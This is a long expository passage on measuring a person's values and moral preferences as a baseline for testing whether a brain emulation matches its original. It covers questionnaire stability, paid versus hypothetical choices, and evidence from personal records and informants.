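Games and dilemmas show what the original person chooses when a tester sets the terms. Questionnaires record stated preferences, and they can cover topics that no short task can, such as religion, adventure or obedience to parents. Psychologists have two well-tested kinds, one about a person's goals in life and one about what the person considers right and wrong. People's answers to both stay fairly steady for years.

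### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as the criteria people use to judge actions, people and events. He identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so those in the first and last rows are also neighbours.

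| Value | What someone who scores high cares about | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for themselves | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that other people recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, wealth and control over others | Self-enhancement |
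| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Following rules and not upsetting people | Conservation |
| Tradition | Customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel torn between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. A woman who takes a job abroad for adventure, for example, gives up some security.

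The usual test is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them. One description, scored under self-direction, is of somebody who enjoys having new ideas and doing things their own way. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes the scoring for a 21-item version, with three items for universalism and two for each of the other values. Scorers reverse the answers so that 6 means "very much like me" and 1 means "not like me at all".

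Two items per value are few for measuring one person, since changing one answer by one point moves the score by half a point. A newer version has 57 items and divides the circle into 19 narrower values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Reliability here means that the items for one value agree with one another, not that people give the same answers a month later. Still, the longer version is better for a baseline because it adds only a few minutes.

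### Subtracting the person's own average

Some people rate nearly every description as like them, and others hardly any. GESIS therefore recommends centring the scores:

centred score = average answer for that value − average answer to all 21 items

In this invented example, emulation A has the same priorities as the original but rates everything one point higher. Emulation B has different priorities.

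| | Original: raw | Original: centred | Emulation A: raw | Emulation A: centred | Emulation B: raw | Emulation B: centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | +1.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement | 4.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Power | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average of all 21 items | 4.0 | | 5.0 | | 4.0 | |

A looks changed on every value in the raw scores, but its centred scores match the original's exactly. B's average is the same as the original's, so the change in its priorities still shows after centring.

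Centring can also hide a fault. If an emulation rated everything one point lower than the original person did, its centred scores would still match perfectly, although it might have stopped caring much about anything. Borg and Bardi found that centred ratings give a cleaner circle of values than raw ratings do, but also that a person's average rating can be meaningful. The testers should therefore report the average beside the centred scores.

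Testers should also check the raw answers, because centring makes each value's score depend on all the answers. If both benevolence answers fell by two points and nothing else changed, the overall average would drop by 0.19 and every other centred score would rise by 0.19. The emulation would look slightly more ambitious and pious, although only its concern for the people close to it had changed.

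### Rank, average and profile over the years

How people rank relative to one another on each value is quite stable over several years. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 across the ten values between the first two waves and 0.77 between the second and third. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and found value priorities highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

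A correlation of 0.69 gives a smallest detectable change of about 1.5 SD by the earlier formula, though it should be smaller for baseline sessions only a few weeks apart.

The group's averages also changed in the eight-year study. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important, achievement became less important, and openness to change held steady. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, which used other scales over three years, reports a fall in materialism and unmitigated self-interest. An emulation tested years after the scan could show similar modest shifts without being faulty.

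For a test of one person, the most relevant kind of stability is in the shape of the person's profile, meaning which values they rank high and which low. For 75% of the people whom Vecchione and colleagues tested, the correlation between their own first and second profiles was above 0.45, and between the second and third it was above 0.61. Those figures look reassuring, but most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so the profiles of two strangers usually correlate as well. Here is an invented case with four centred values:

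| Value | Average person | Original | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Self-direction | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Power | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The original's profile and the emulation's correlate at 0.72, even though the original valued achievement almost as much as independence and the emulation values independence far more than achievement. If the testers subtract the average person's profile from both, the correlation becomes −1, because wherever the original differed from the average, the emulation differs in the opposite direction.

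Psychologists use the term "distinctive profile stability" for profile stability measured after subtracting the average profile. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a three-year panel study, reports an overall profile stability of 0.66 and a distinctive one of 0.45. Adolescents are still changing quickly, and rank-order stability in the study was only 0.30 to 0.56, so an adult's figures would probably be higher. The gap between overall and distinctive stability also applies to adults. Testers should therefore use the distinctive profile to judge whether the emulation resembles this person and not just people in general.

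In both the adolescent and the young adult studies, when one value rose, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise too. If several neighbouring values shifted together in an emulation, that would look more like a real change of outlook than noise. It would be less safe to dismiss shifts scattered around the circle as noise, because a fault in scanning or modelling need not follow the pattern of ordinary human change.

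### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment grows out of a few basic concerns. The questionnaire in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) covers five: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether somebody suffered, are when they decide whether something is wrong. They also rate their agreement with moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot when poor children inherit nothing.

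Each foundation has six items, and its total runs from 0 to 30. According to *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for harm, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Liberals tend to score a little higher on harm and fairness and much lower on the other three. Two extra questions identify respondents who are not paying attention, which would be useful with an emulation whose comprehension is in doubt.

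The relevance ratings are the weaker half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably*, Jonathan Haidt (2016), who helped create the questionnaire, found that 20 relevance items covering five concerns had an internal consistency of 0.85, against 0.73 for 20 agree-or-disagree statements. The relevance items were supposed to measure different things, so he takes the high figure as a sign that some people rate everything as relevant. He also thinks these items may capture people's theories about their own morality, while the statements come closer to how they make moral judgments. The statements are therefore more useful for a baseline that already relies heavily on self-image.

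The five-part scoring also has a problem, since *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing statistical models of the questionnaire, including the five-foundation one, fitted people's answers poorly. A 2023 revision by Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others drops the relevance section and splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned). An emulation that moved from one idea of fairness to the other might get the same fairness score on the old version but different equality and proportionality scores on the new one. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that the research covered 25 populations in seven languages, but only people educated enough to complete an online survey.

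### Whether moral scores drift

Rehren compares several retests of the original questionnaire. The 2011 figures come from 123 students. Oliver Curry and colleagues retested 137 older adults, and the panel followed 127 people. All the figures are correlations between sessions.

| Foundation | Graham and colleagues, 37 days | Curry and colleagues, 30 days | Panel, 1 year | Panel, 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
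| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Curry's participants answered less consistently over a month than the panel did over two and a half years. If people's moral views drifted steadily, consistency should be lowest over the longest gap. Ordinary noise and differences between samples seem to affect consistency more than the passage of time does, at least over a few years.

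The best-known evidence for drift comes from Australian twins. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues measured the twins' moral foundations twice, about two years apart. They found that individuals' scores changed substantially, with little sign that these changes explained changes in political attitudes.

Haidt objects that the first wave used only two items per foundation. When he scored the same ten items in a dataset of 28,596 people, their average internal consistency was 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full questionnaire. The second wave used a 20-item version, which scored 0.71. Even if none of the twins had changed, scores from the two waves could correlate at no more than about √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61. Smith and colleagues had defended the short version by showing that it correlated with the longer one at 0.73 to 0.88. But the longer one contains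 the same items, and Haidt got 0.74 by repeating the calculation with random digits. He has a stake in the theory, but the arithmetic is sound, and the twin study doesn't separate changes in the twins from poor measurement.

The panel is better evidence. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), who ran it, argue in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations. If so, an emulation whose politics had shifted might later give different moral answers without any direct change in its moral sense. The original person should therefore answer questions about politics too, so that testers can see whether the emulation's political and moral answers changed together.

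Single answers in the panel were less steady than one would expect from the table. Over two and a half years, 13% to 20% of answers crossed the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing. People who had crossed it once had about five times the odds of crossing it again a year later. Answers to the dilemmas wavered in much the same way, so testers should compare whole scores rather than single answers.

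Curry and colleagues also retested a questionnaire based on the idea that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Over the same month and in the same people, its seven scores had retest correlations of 0.66 to 0.87, compared with 0.46 to 0.75 for the moral foundations questionnaire. This comparison comes from one sample, and the researchers had designed the new questionnaire themselves. Its family scale had the highest correlation, 0.87, and covers duties to relatives, which games with strangers leave out, so it is worth including in the battery.

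### How well the answers predict what people do

Moral foundation scores correlate with where people place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. In Haidt's dataset, the absolute correlations ranged from 0.29 for harm to 0.55 for authority and averaged 0.45. With the two-item version, the average fell to 0.29.

A correlation of 0.45 is respectable for psychology, but it only slightly narrows the range of likely positions for one person. Once the tester knows the person's score, the spread of likely positions is √(1 − r²) times the spread in the whole population, or 89% as wide when r = 0.45. Political self-placement is also a self-description, so some of the correlation probably comes from people describing themselves consistently.

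Stated values can correlate much more weakly with actual choices. In the research on risk described earlier, self-ratings correlated with behaviour in laboratory tasks at about 0.1 or less. At that level, knowing a person's self-rating would narrow the spread of their predicted behaviour by less than 1%. Measurement noise explains part of this weak correlation. If a value score had a reliability of 0.7 and a single choice task 0.25, their correlation couldn't exceed 0.42 even if the value fully determined the choice.

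So even if the emulation's stated values matched the person's, testers would learn little about whether it will help a neighbour or repay a loan. They would have to observe that separately.

### What a matching profile is worth

As with the self-rating of risk, an emulation could give the same answers as the original from memory alone. A father's emulation that remembers caring for his children could sincerely rate benevolence as highly as he did, even if it no longer felt any urge to call them.

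A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound emulation matches its original's profile 95% of the time, and that one with a motivational error still matches 80% of the time because it remembers what it used to be like. If the testers initially put the probability of a fault at 50%, a match lowers it only to 46%, while a mismatch raises it to 80%. The testers would still need to explain the mismatch, since the emulation might have misread the items or found that some no longer apply to its life.

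The comparison is more useful alongside the results of the games. If the emulation rates benevolence and universalism as the original did but gives far less on the sliders, it may have kept the original's self-image but lost the motive behind it, so a motivational error is worth investigating. If its ratings have changed but its giving hasn't, only its self-image may have changed.

Other people can also answer the questionnaire about the original. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that acquaintances' reports of someone's values were no less stable over three years than the person's own reports, both in how the person ranked within the sample and in the order of their values. A sister could fill in the questionnaire about the original before the scan and about the emulation some months after it, judging the emulation only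 by what it has done. Her answers would depend on her own memories rather than the emulation's, and her hopes or fears could bias them. Asking two or three relatives who don't compare notes would make such bias easier to spot.

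## Choosing between real stakes and hypothetical questions

A person can tick "very much like me" beside a description of a generous person without giving up any money, but being generous in a giving task with real stakes means giving some up. Testers could run nearly all the lottery, discounting and giving tasks either for real money, which an emulation might have no use for, or as questions that begin "Imagine that…". Whether real money changes people's answers depends on the task and the size of the sums.

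### Paying for one choice

Economists call a task incentive-compatible if people do best by choosing what they actually prefer. Experimenters usually achieve this by announcing beforehand that they will draw one of the person's choices at random and pay it out. Suppose a woman answers 20 questions that offer money now or later. If she would rather wait in question 7 but asks for the immediate sum, her answer only matters if question 7 is drawn. In that case she gets the option she liked less, so she has no reason to misstate her preference. Paying for all 20 answers would cost more, and her winnings on early questions might affect her later answers.

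Paying for one randomly chosen question works only if people treat each question as though it were the only one, and it lowers the expected cost of a mistake. In row 5 of the Holt and Laury lottery list, the safe option pays 18 cents less on average than the risky one. Because only one row in ten is paid, choosing the safe option costs less than 2 cents on average. Holt and Laury thought the random draw probably weakened the incentive, which was one reason they also tried much larger prizes.

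Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, give the two usual arguments for real money. Without it, people may take bigger gambles, and they may answer carelessly. Psychologists are more inclined to assume that volunteers will make an effort anyway. The paper also summarises an older review of 74 experiments, which found that pay mattered in tasks such as recall, where trying harder helps, but not in choices between gambles.

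### Small and large gambles

Holt and Laury's own results are the main exception. They gave people the ten-row list with its ordinary prizes, then with much larger imaginary prizes, and then with the same large prizes in cash. The table shows the average number of safe choices.

| Large prizes, as a multiple of the ordinary ones | People | Ordinary prizes, paid | Large prizes, imaginary | Large prizes, paid |
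|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People answered questions about large imaginary prizes much as they answered questions about a few real dollars. When the large prizes were real, they became more cautious. At 90 times the ordinary prizes, the risky option paid either $346.50 or $9, and 6 of the 18 people chose the safe option in every row until the last, where the risky option was certain to pay the higher prize. Answers were also slightly more erratic when the prizes were imaginary. Between 8% and 10% of people switched back from the risky option to the safe one, compared with about 5.5% in the two largest paid rounds.

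Other economists objected that everyone had seen the ordinary list before the large paid one, so the order might explain the change. Holt and Laury ran new sessions in 2005 to remove this problem, and real money still changed the number of safe choices by about one.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues compared payment methods at small stakes, using a five-row version of the list. They randomly assigned people to real payment, no payment, or a one-in-ten chance of payment.

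| Where | People | Safe choices out of 5, paid | Safe choices out of 5, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Seville | 179 | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| Parents in rural Nigeria | 360 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Parents in a Honduran town | 360 | 2.00 | 2.14 |

In all three places, the results ruled out an average difference as large as one safe choice between paid and unpaid answers. The Seville students with a one-in-ten chance of payment chose more riskily, averaging 2.33 safe choices, though the difference in averages could have been due to chance. A baseline battery doesn't need this payment method, which saves money only when there are many people to pay.

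Both sets of results make sense if people can imagine winning or losing €10 but can't predict how they would feel with hundreds of dollars at stake. This difference between real and imagined stakes could mislead anyone testing an emulation. Suppose the original person answered questions about large imaginary prizes and made five safe choices, which puts ρ, the measure of risk aversion, between 0.15 and 0.41. If the emulation then played for real money and made seven, its ρ would be between 0.68 and 0.97. It would look much more cautious than the original, although the original might also have made seven safe choices for real money.

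People also differed in how they responded to real stakes. Of the 93 who faced both the real and hypothetical versions at 20 times the ordinary prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. The gap between what someone says they would risk and what they do risk therefore depends partly on the person, and the baseline could record it by having the original complete the same list both ways. Paying out large sums probably wouldn't disturb later sessions. Among the people who won Holt and Laury's $77 prize, 21 made as many safe choices on the final list with ordinary prizes as on the first, 11 made more and 14 made fewer.

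Real money doesn't necessarily make people more consistent. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) raised the stakes in the Allais paradox, a set of lottery choices in which people tend to contradict the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and the contradictions became more common. Large stakes would be useful for learning how the original behaves when a lot of money is involved, not for getting more consistent answers.

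### Patience with and without payment

Paying people for their choices between earlier and later rewards is awkward. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, point out that the later payment has to be as certain and as easy to collect as the immediate one. Otherwise someone who distrusts the experimenter may take the money now and look impatient. People who expect high inflation also have reason to take the money now, and those who can earn interest at a bank may compare the offer with the bank's rate.

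Real payment seems to make little difference to people's answers. Each person made 20 choices between an earlier and a later sum of money, half comparing today with one month from now and half comparing one month with seven months. Among 120 students in Seville, paid and unpaid answers were almost identical. Among 721 people in Nigeria, the averages again matched, but answers about the longer delay varied more from person to person when the money was hypothetical. The Nigerian result may not mean much, because about 80% of participants there chose the earlier sum every time.

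The published version, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022), adds a large British sample for a total of 2,038 people. It rules out an average difference of more than 0.18 standard deviations between unpaid and paid answers. An average effect that small would be too small to detect against the ordinary variation in one person's answers, even with four sessions each.

### Giving imaginary money away

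People can be more generous when the money is hypothetical. Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, found that players in the dictator game kept more for themselves when the money was real. Offers in the ultimatum game, which the other player can refuse, changed much less. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn that their results on patience don't carry over to social preferences, where real money clearly matters.

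Hypothetical questions about giving may still show who is more generous than whom. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *The Preference Survey Module*, tested 409 students in Bonn in two sessions a week apart. For each preference, the students made paid choices in one session and answered about 30 survey questions in the other. Falk and colleagues then selected the two questions that best predicted the paid choices. One of the two was usually a hypothetical version of the paid task. For altruism, the question was how much of a €1,000 lottery win the person would give to charity.

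In *The Preference Survey Module*, Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) repeated the part on social preferences with 102 students in Tehran. The table shows how closely survey answers matched paid choices in each city, and how well the paid choices of 44 people in Bonn predicted their own choices a week later.

| Preference | Best two questions and paid choices, Bonn | Paid choices repeated after a week, Bonn | Hypothetical version and paid choices, Tehran |
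|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.41 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Patience | 0.59 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Giving to charity | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Repaying trust | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The questions seem to predict paid choices about as well as earlier paid choices do, but only if the week-apart figures are correlations. Falk and colleagues also call them squared correlations, in which case the true correlations run from 0.59 to 0.82 and the questions did clearly worse than earlier paid choices. The Bonn figures also overstate how well the questions predict, because the researchers calculated them on the same students they had used to choose the questions. In a separate group of 80 students, the correlation for patience held up at 0.59, but the one for trust fell to 0.26.

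Self-descriptions predicted behavior poorly in Tehran. Agreement that people have only the best intentions correlated with trust at just 0.08. Another question asked how large a gift the person would give a stranger who had driven them to their destination when they were lost. The answers predicted whether students in Bonn repaid trust, but not whether students in Tehran did. Kosfeld and Sharafi suspect that such a lift is ordinary politeness in Iran and an unusual kindness in Germany. The question could also mean something different to an emulation that no longer travels by car, so hypothetical versions of the games are safer.

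None of this shows that a person gives the same amount when the money is real as when it is hypothetical. Someone who says they would give £40 but actually gives £15 could still rank above the same participants both times.

### Real victims

Moral dilemmas are the hardest tasks to run with real stakes. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) let people keep money in exchange for painful electric shocks to someone else. They kept more than people who only imagined the choice said they would. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, the predictions moved closer to what people did. Hypothetical questions in the battery should therefore spell out who gets hurt, how badly, and what the person answering gains.

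*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) describes a real version of the trolley problem. A machine was about to shock five mice, and participants could press a button to shock one other mouse instead. About 84% pressed it, while about 66% of people who only imagined the scene said they would. Participants' answers to a set of ordinary trolley dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

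Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reply that psychologists use dilemmas mainly to study how people reach moral judgments, not to predict what they will do. The possible correlation is also limited when 84% of people make the same yes-or-no choice. Even a normally distributed score that ranked everybody perfectly by willingness to press would correlate with that choice at only about 0.66, and noise in the single choice would lower that further. The experiment is decent evidence that people act differently when the victims seem real, but weaker evidence that dilemma answers don't predict conduct.

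No mouse received a shock, and the experiment depended on participants not knowing that. An emulation would probably remember being told the truth afterwards, so testers couldn't deceive it in the same way. Any real moral choice in the battery would have to be presented honestly both before the scan and when testing the emulation. For example, the participant could decide each time whether a real £50 should pay for one named patient's treatment or for vaccines for many strangers.

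### What a reward is worth to an emulation

Money matters to most people because of what they can do with it. An emulation wouldn't need groceries, but it might want more computing time or a birthday present for its sister. It might find £10 trivial or need it desperately. The same sum could therefore be a different stake for the emulation than for the original person, and a change in its choices might only reflect its new needs.

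It is also unclear who would own the money. No court has had to decide whether an emulation can hold property. If it can't, a trustee could hold the money and spend it as the emulation asks. But if the emulation doubted the trustee would do this, the payment would be little better than a hypothetical one.

Delayed payments have a further problem when the scan falls between the choice and the payment. If scanning destroys the brain, the money would presumably go to the original's heirs unless she had arranged for it to reach the emulation. She might also doubt that the emulation would work, or that it would be her. Take the woman from the earlier example, to whom £100 in 180 days was worth £67. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the money will reach somebody she regards as herself, and we leave aside her attitude to risk, the offer is worth only 0.8 × £67, or about £54. The formula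 then gives

k = (100/54 − 1) / 180 ≈ 0.0047 per day

instead of 0.0027. She looks much less patient, although only her confidence in being paid has changed. The emulation has already come through the scan and no longer has that doubt. If its patience were the same as hers, its k would be 0.0027, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it had become more patient. And if she thinks of the emulation as somebody else, her answer measures generosity as much as patience.

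Testers could avoid this by scheduling every delayed payment before the scan, but that rules out delays of a year or more unless the sessions start very early. Since real payment barely affects discounting, it would be simpler to ask hypothetical questions and tell the original to assume that she will certainly receive the money herself.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
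|---|---|---|
| Pay the person | Most published research on paid choices does this | The emulation may be unable to own the money, or may value it differently |
| Pay a charity of their choice | The recipient is the same before and after the scan | It shows concern for others, not what the person wants for themselves |
| Let the emulation's choices decide its own running time or storage | It has something real to gain or lose | The original never faced these choices, so there is no baseline |
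| Ask hypothetical questions both times | Wording and amounts stay identical | The answers are a poor guide to large stakes and to generosity |

Charity payments are the most promising way to keep some real stakes. At each session, the testers could let the original divide £20 among five charities she had named, and pay the charities that day. The emulation would later divide £20 among the same five. Neither has to own anything, although a charity's work or reputation might change in the meantime. To see what each would give up for others, the testers could offer a choice between £20 for a charity and something both the original and the emulation can enjoy, such as an hour's call with a friend. Researchers would first need to test how consistently people make that choice.

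Binding choices about computing time, such as whether to give up ten minutes of running time to help someone, are more useful for checking the emulation's questionnaire answers. The testers should never put at stake anything the emulation needs to keep running, because choices it made while frightened would reveal little about its ordinary values.

Hypothetical questions are good enough for patience and small gambles, provided the original and the emulation both get them. If hypothetical questions make both seem bolder by the same amount, the effect cancels out of the comparison. It won't cancel if the emulation finds cash harder to imagine than the original did. For generosity, the testers should use real charity payments both before the scan and when testing the emulation, and add the hypothetical giving games. The original should also complete one lottery list for large real prizes before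 the scan, alongside the imaginary version. If the emulation can own money when it is tested, it can do the same, and the testers can check whether it is still more cautious with real prizes than with imaginary ones.

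## Adding records from ordinary life

A laboratory task covers only the parts of a person's life that the tester thought to ask about. The sliders can show how a woman treats a stranger, but not that she has rung her brother every Sunday for twenty years. A lottery list wouldn't reveal the dialect dictionary she has been compiling since 1998, or her habit of walking home when she could take the bus. Testers also can't offer stakes as high as some she has already faced. If she once turned down a job paying £15,000 a year more because it would have taken her away from her father, that refusal is better evidence of her attachment to him than any division of £20.

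A person's bank statements, messages and diaries contain traces of her preferences and values, and she didn't produce them for a test. But they are incomplete and hard to score, and they contain a lot of information about other people.

| Record | What it can test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and card statements | What she gives up money for, and how regularly she saves | Rent, groceries and presents reflect other people's needs as well as her tastes |
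| Donations | Which causes she paid for when no experimenter was watching | Many gifts follow a friend's request or an old standing order |
| Messages and call logs | Whom she contacts, how often, and what she does when they need help | Half the content belongs to someone else |
| Diaries | Long-term projects, regrets and reasons | People may write mostly on unusual days |
| Calendars and phone logs | How she actually spends her free hours | An emulation's days would have a different shape |
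| Long interviews | The history behind her commitments | She chooses what to tell |
| Reports from people who know her | Conduct she doesn't notice or wouldn't admit | Friends have loyalties and grudges |

### Earlier attempts to capture a person

The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge has worked on recording whole personalities for more than twenty years. Bainbridge (2006) distinguished two ways of transferring a person to a computer, mapping the connections in the brain and recording behaviour, and concentrated on the second. He relied mainly on very long questionnaires. In *Whole-Personality Emulation*, Bainbridge (2012) used a phone app to collect answers from 3,267 people across the United States, with the idea that software agents could later take on their profiles.

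The app eventually reached 5,081 people, Bainbridge reports in an essay for Terasem Movement Transreligion's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023). Each person rated 100 descriptions twice, once for how good it is to be like that and once for how well the description fitted them. The two ratings correlated at 0.54 for loving order and regularity but only 0.19 for worrying about things. A baseline battery could use the same paired ratings, because they separate what someone admires from what they believe they are.

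A related project, CyBeRev, asks its users thousands of Bainbridge's questions, including what they hope for in a world a century from now. The blog Futurismic quotes an official of the Terasem Movement, the non-profit that funds the project, as saying that the full set would take five years at an hour a day. That is about 1,800 hours, nearly all of it spent recording stated preferences. Bainbridge himself wrote in 2006 that rating oneself is arguably a measure of self-image, and that ratings by people who know the person well might be more objective. In the 2023 essay he added that complete validity might also require measuring behaviour in real settings.

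In 2012 Terasem's leader, Martine Rothblatt, announced a "multi-decade" experiment on mind uploading. Psychologists would review a person's digitised interactions, collected in a database called a mindfile, and interview software built from the same database. The two assessments would then be compared to test whether the software had a consciousness comparable to the person's.

So far, these projects have shown that people will supply large amounts of information about themselves, but not that software built from the answers would choose as the person does. The title of Ruben Novoa's 2025 article in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?", suggests that the experiment was still some way from a result.

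If builders make the software from the mindfile and psychologists then compare it with the same file, a good match may show only that the software copies well. The builders could fix this by withholding part of the file from the software. An emulation made from a brain scan seems less prone to this problem, since its builders wouldn't need the diaries and bank statements, but it would have memories of its own.

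### How much the records reveal

Most research on everyday records measures how well a computer can use them to predict a person's questionnaire scores. The best-known result comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). In that study, 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Predictions from the pages and items they had "liked" on Facebook correlated with their scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (Stanford News, 2015) reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse.

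The friends were at a disadvantage because they filled in only a 10-item form. Likes are also partly a display for other people, so Likes may agree with a questionnaire because both reflect how someone wants to appear. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the computer's judgments also predicted people's health, politics and substance use better than the friends' judgments did, and in some of these areas better than the person's own questionnaire scores.

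Spending is less shaped by how people want to appear to others. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, matched a year of bank records from 2,193 users of a British money app with a short survey. Their model used the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, such as supermarkets or insurance, and the shops involved. Its predictions correlated with the survey at 0.15 on average for the Big Five traits and 0.33 for materialism. The average across all the traits was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a model that used only age and gender.

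For values, the nearest equivalent is a list of 1,068 words sorted under Schwartz's ten values, from *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020). The researchers counted these words in people's writing and compared the counts with the writers' questionnaire answers.

The last column of the table shows how useful such correlations are for one person. Suppose the laboratory has a predicted score for the original and two real scores, one from the original and one from a stranger. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the prediction lies closer to the right one is

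(2/π) × arctan √[(1 + r²) / (1 − r²)]

where r is the correlation between predictions and scores. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Record | What it predicted | Correlation | Closer to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes | Big Five traits | 0.56 | 60% |
| Facebook data, average of many studies | Personality scores | 0.34 | 54% |
| A year of spending | Materialism | 0.33 | 53% |
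| A year of spending | Big Five traits, average | 0.15 | 51% |
| Essays about one's values | The same value, seven of ten values | 0.12 to 0.31 | 50% to 53% |
| Facebook posts | The same value, six of ten values | 0.10 to 0.16 | 50% to 51% |

The average in the second row comes from the meta-analysis *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*. Combining several traits would improve the odds, but a personality score inferred from records would still be too unreliable to decide whether an emulation is the right person. Newer systems also use speech, video and social networks, according to the review *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), but they too are trained on data from people who have taken a personality test.

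That training target matters because the baseline battery already contains questionnaires, so a rough prediction of their scores adds little. A record that correlates weakly with those scores can still be useful. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Values in Words* that most popular ways of measuring values have only tenuous links with everyday behaviour, so when a bank statement and a questionnaire disagree, the questionnaire may be the worse guide to how the person behaves. Testers should therefore use the record for the facts it contains directly, such as how much someone gave, to whom and how often.

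Word counts are weaker evidence of a person's values than spending is of generosity, because people write about a value for many reasons. In the essays, people who used more words about power tended to rate independence highly, and those who used more words about kindness tended to rate conformity highly. The counts were also not very steady over time. Among 1,235 bloggers, word scores from two successive years (typically eight months apart) correlated at 0.32 on average, from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition.

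### Asking people who know the original

Ratings by friends and relatives match a person's own ratings of their values far better than word counts do. Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared distinctive profiles, which are what remains after subtracting the average person's profile. The match between a person's own ratings and their word counts was 0.20 for essays and 0.10 for Facebook posts. They cite an earlier study by Dobewall and colleagues in which a close friend or relative filled in the questionnaire about the person, and the distinctive match was 0.66. Part of this large gap must come from using the same form for both ratings.

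Accurate ratings seem to depend on knowing the person. In *The self online*, strangers rated 158 people after reading their Facebook posts. The strangers' ratings correlated with the people's self-ratings at 0.28 for extroversion and about zero for independence.

Informants can also report particular events, which makes them more useful than a second questionnaire alone. The testers could ask a brother when his sister last changed her plans for someone, what she refuses to do for money, and what would make him think something was wrong with her. If he writes his answers down before the scan and she never sees them, the emulation can't recall and imitate them.

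Interviews with the original serve a different purpose, since she can explain the history behind her commitments. The way someone talks is also informative. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes Fast and Funder's finding of moderately high correlations between the words people used in one-hour life-history interviews and descriptions of their personality.

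### Turning a record into a test

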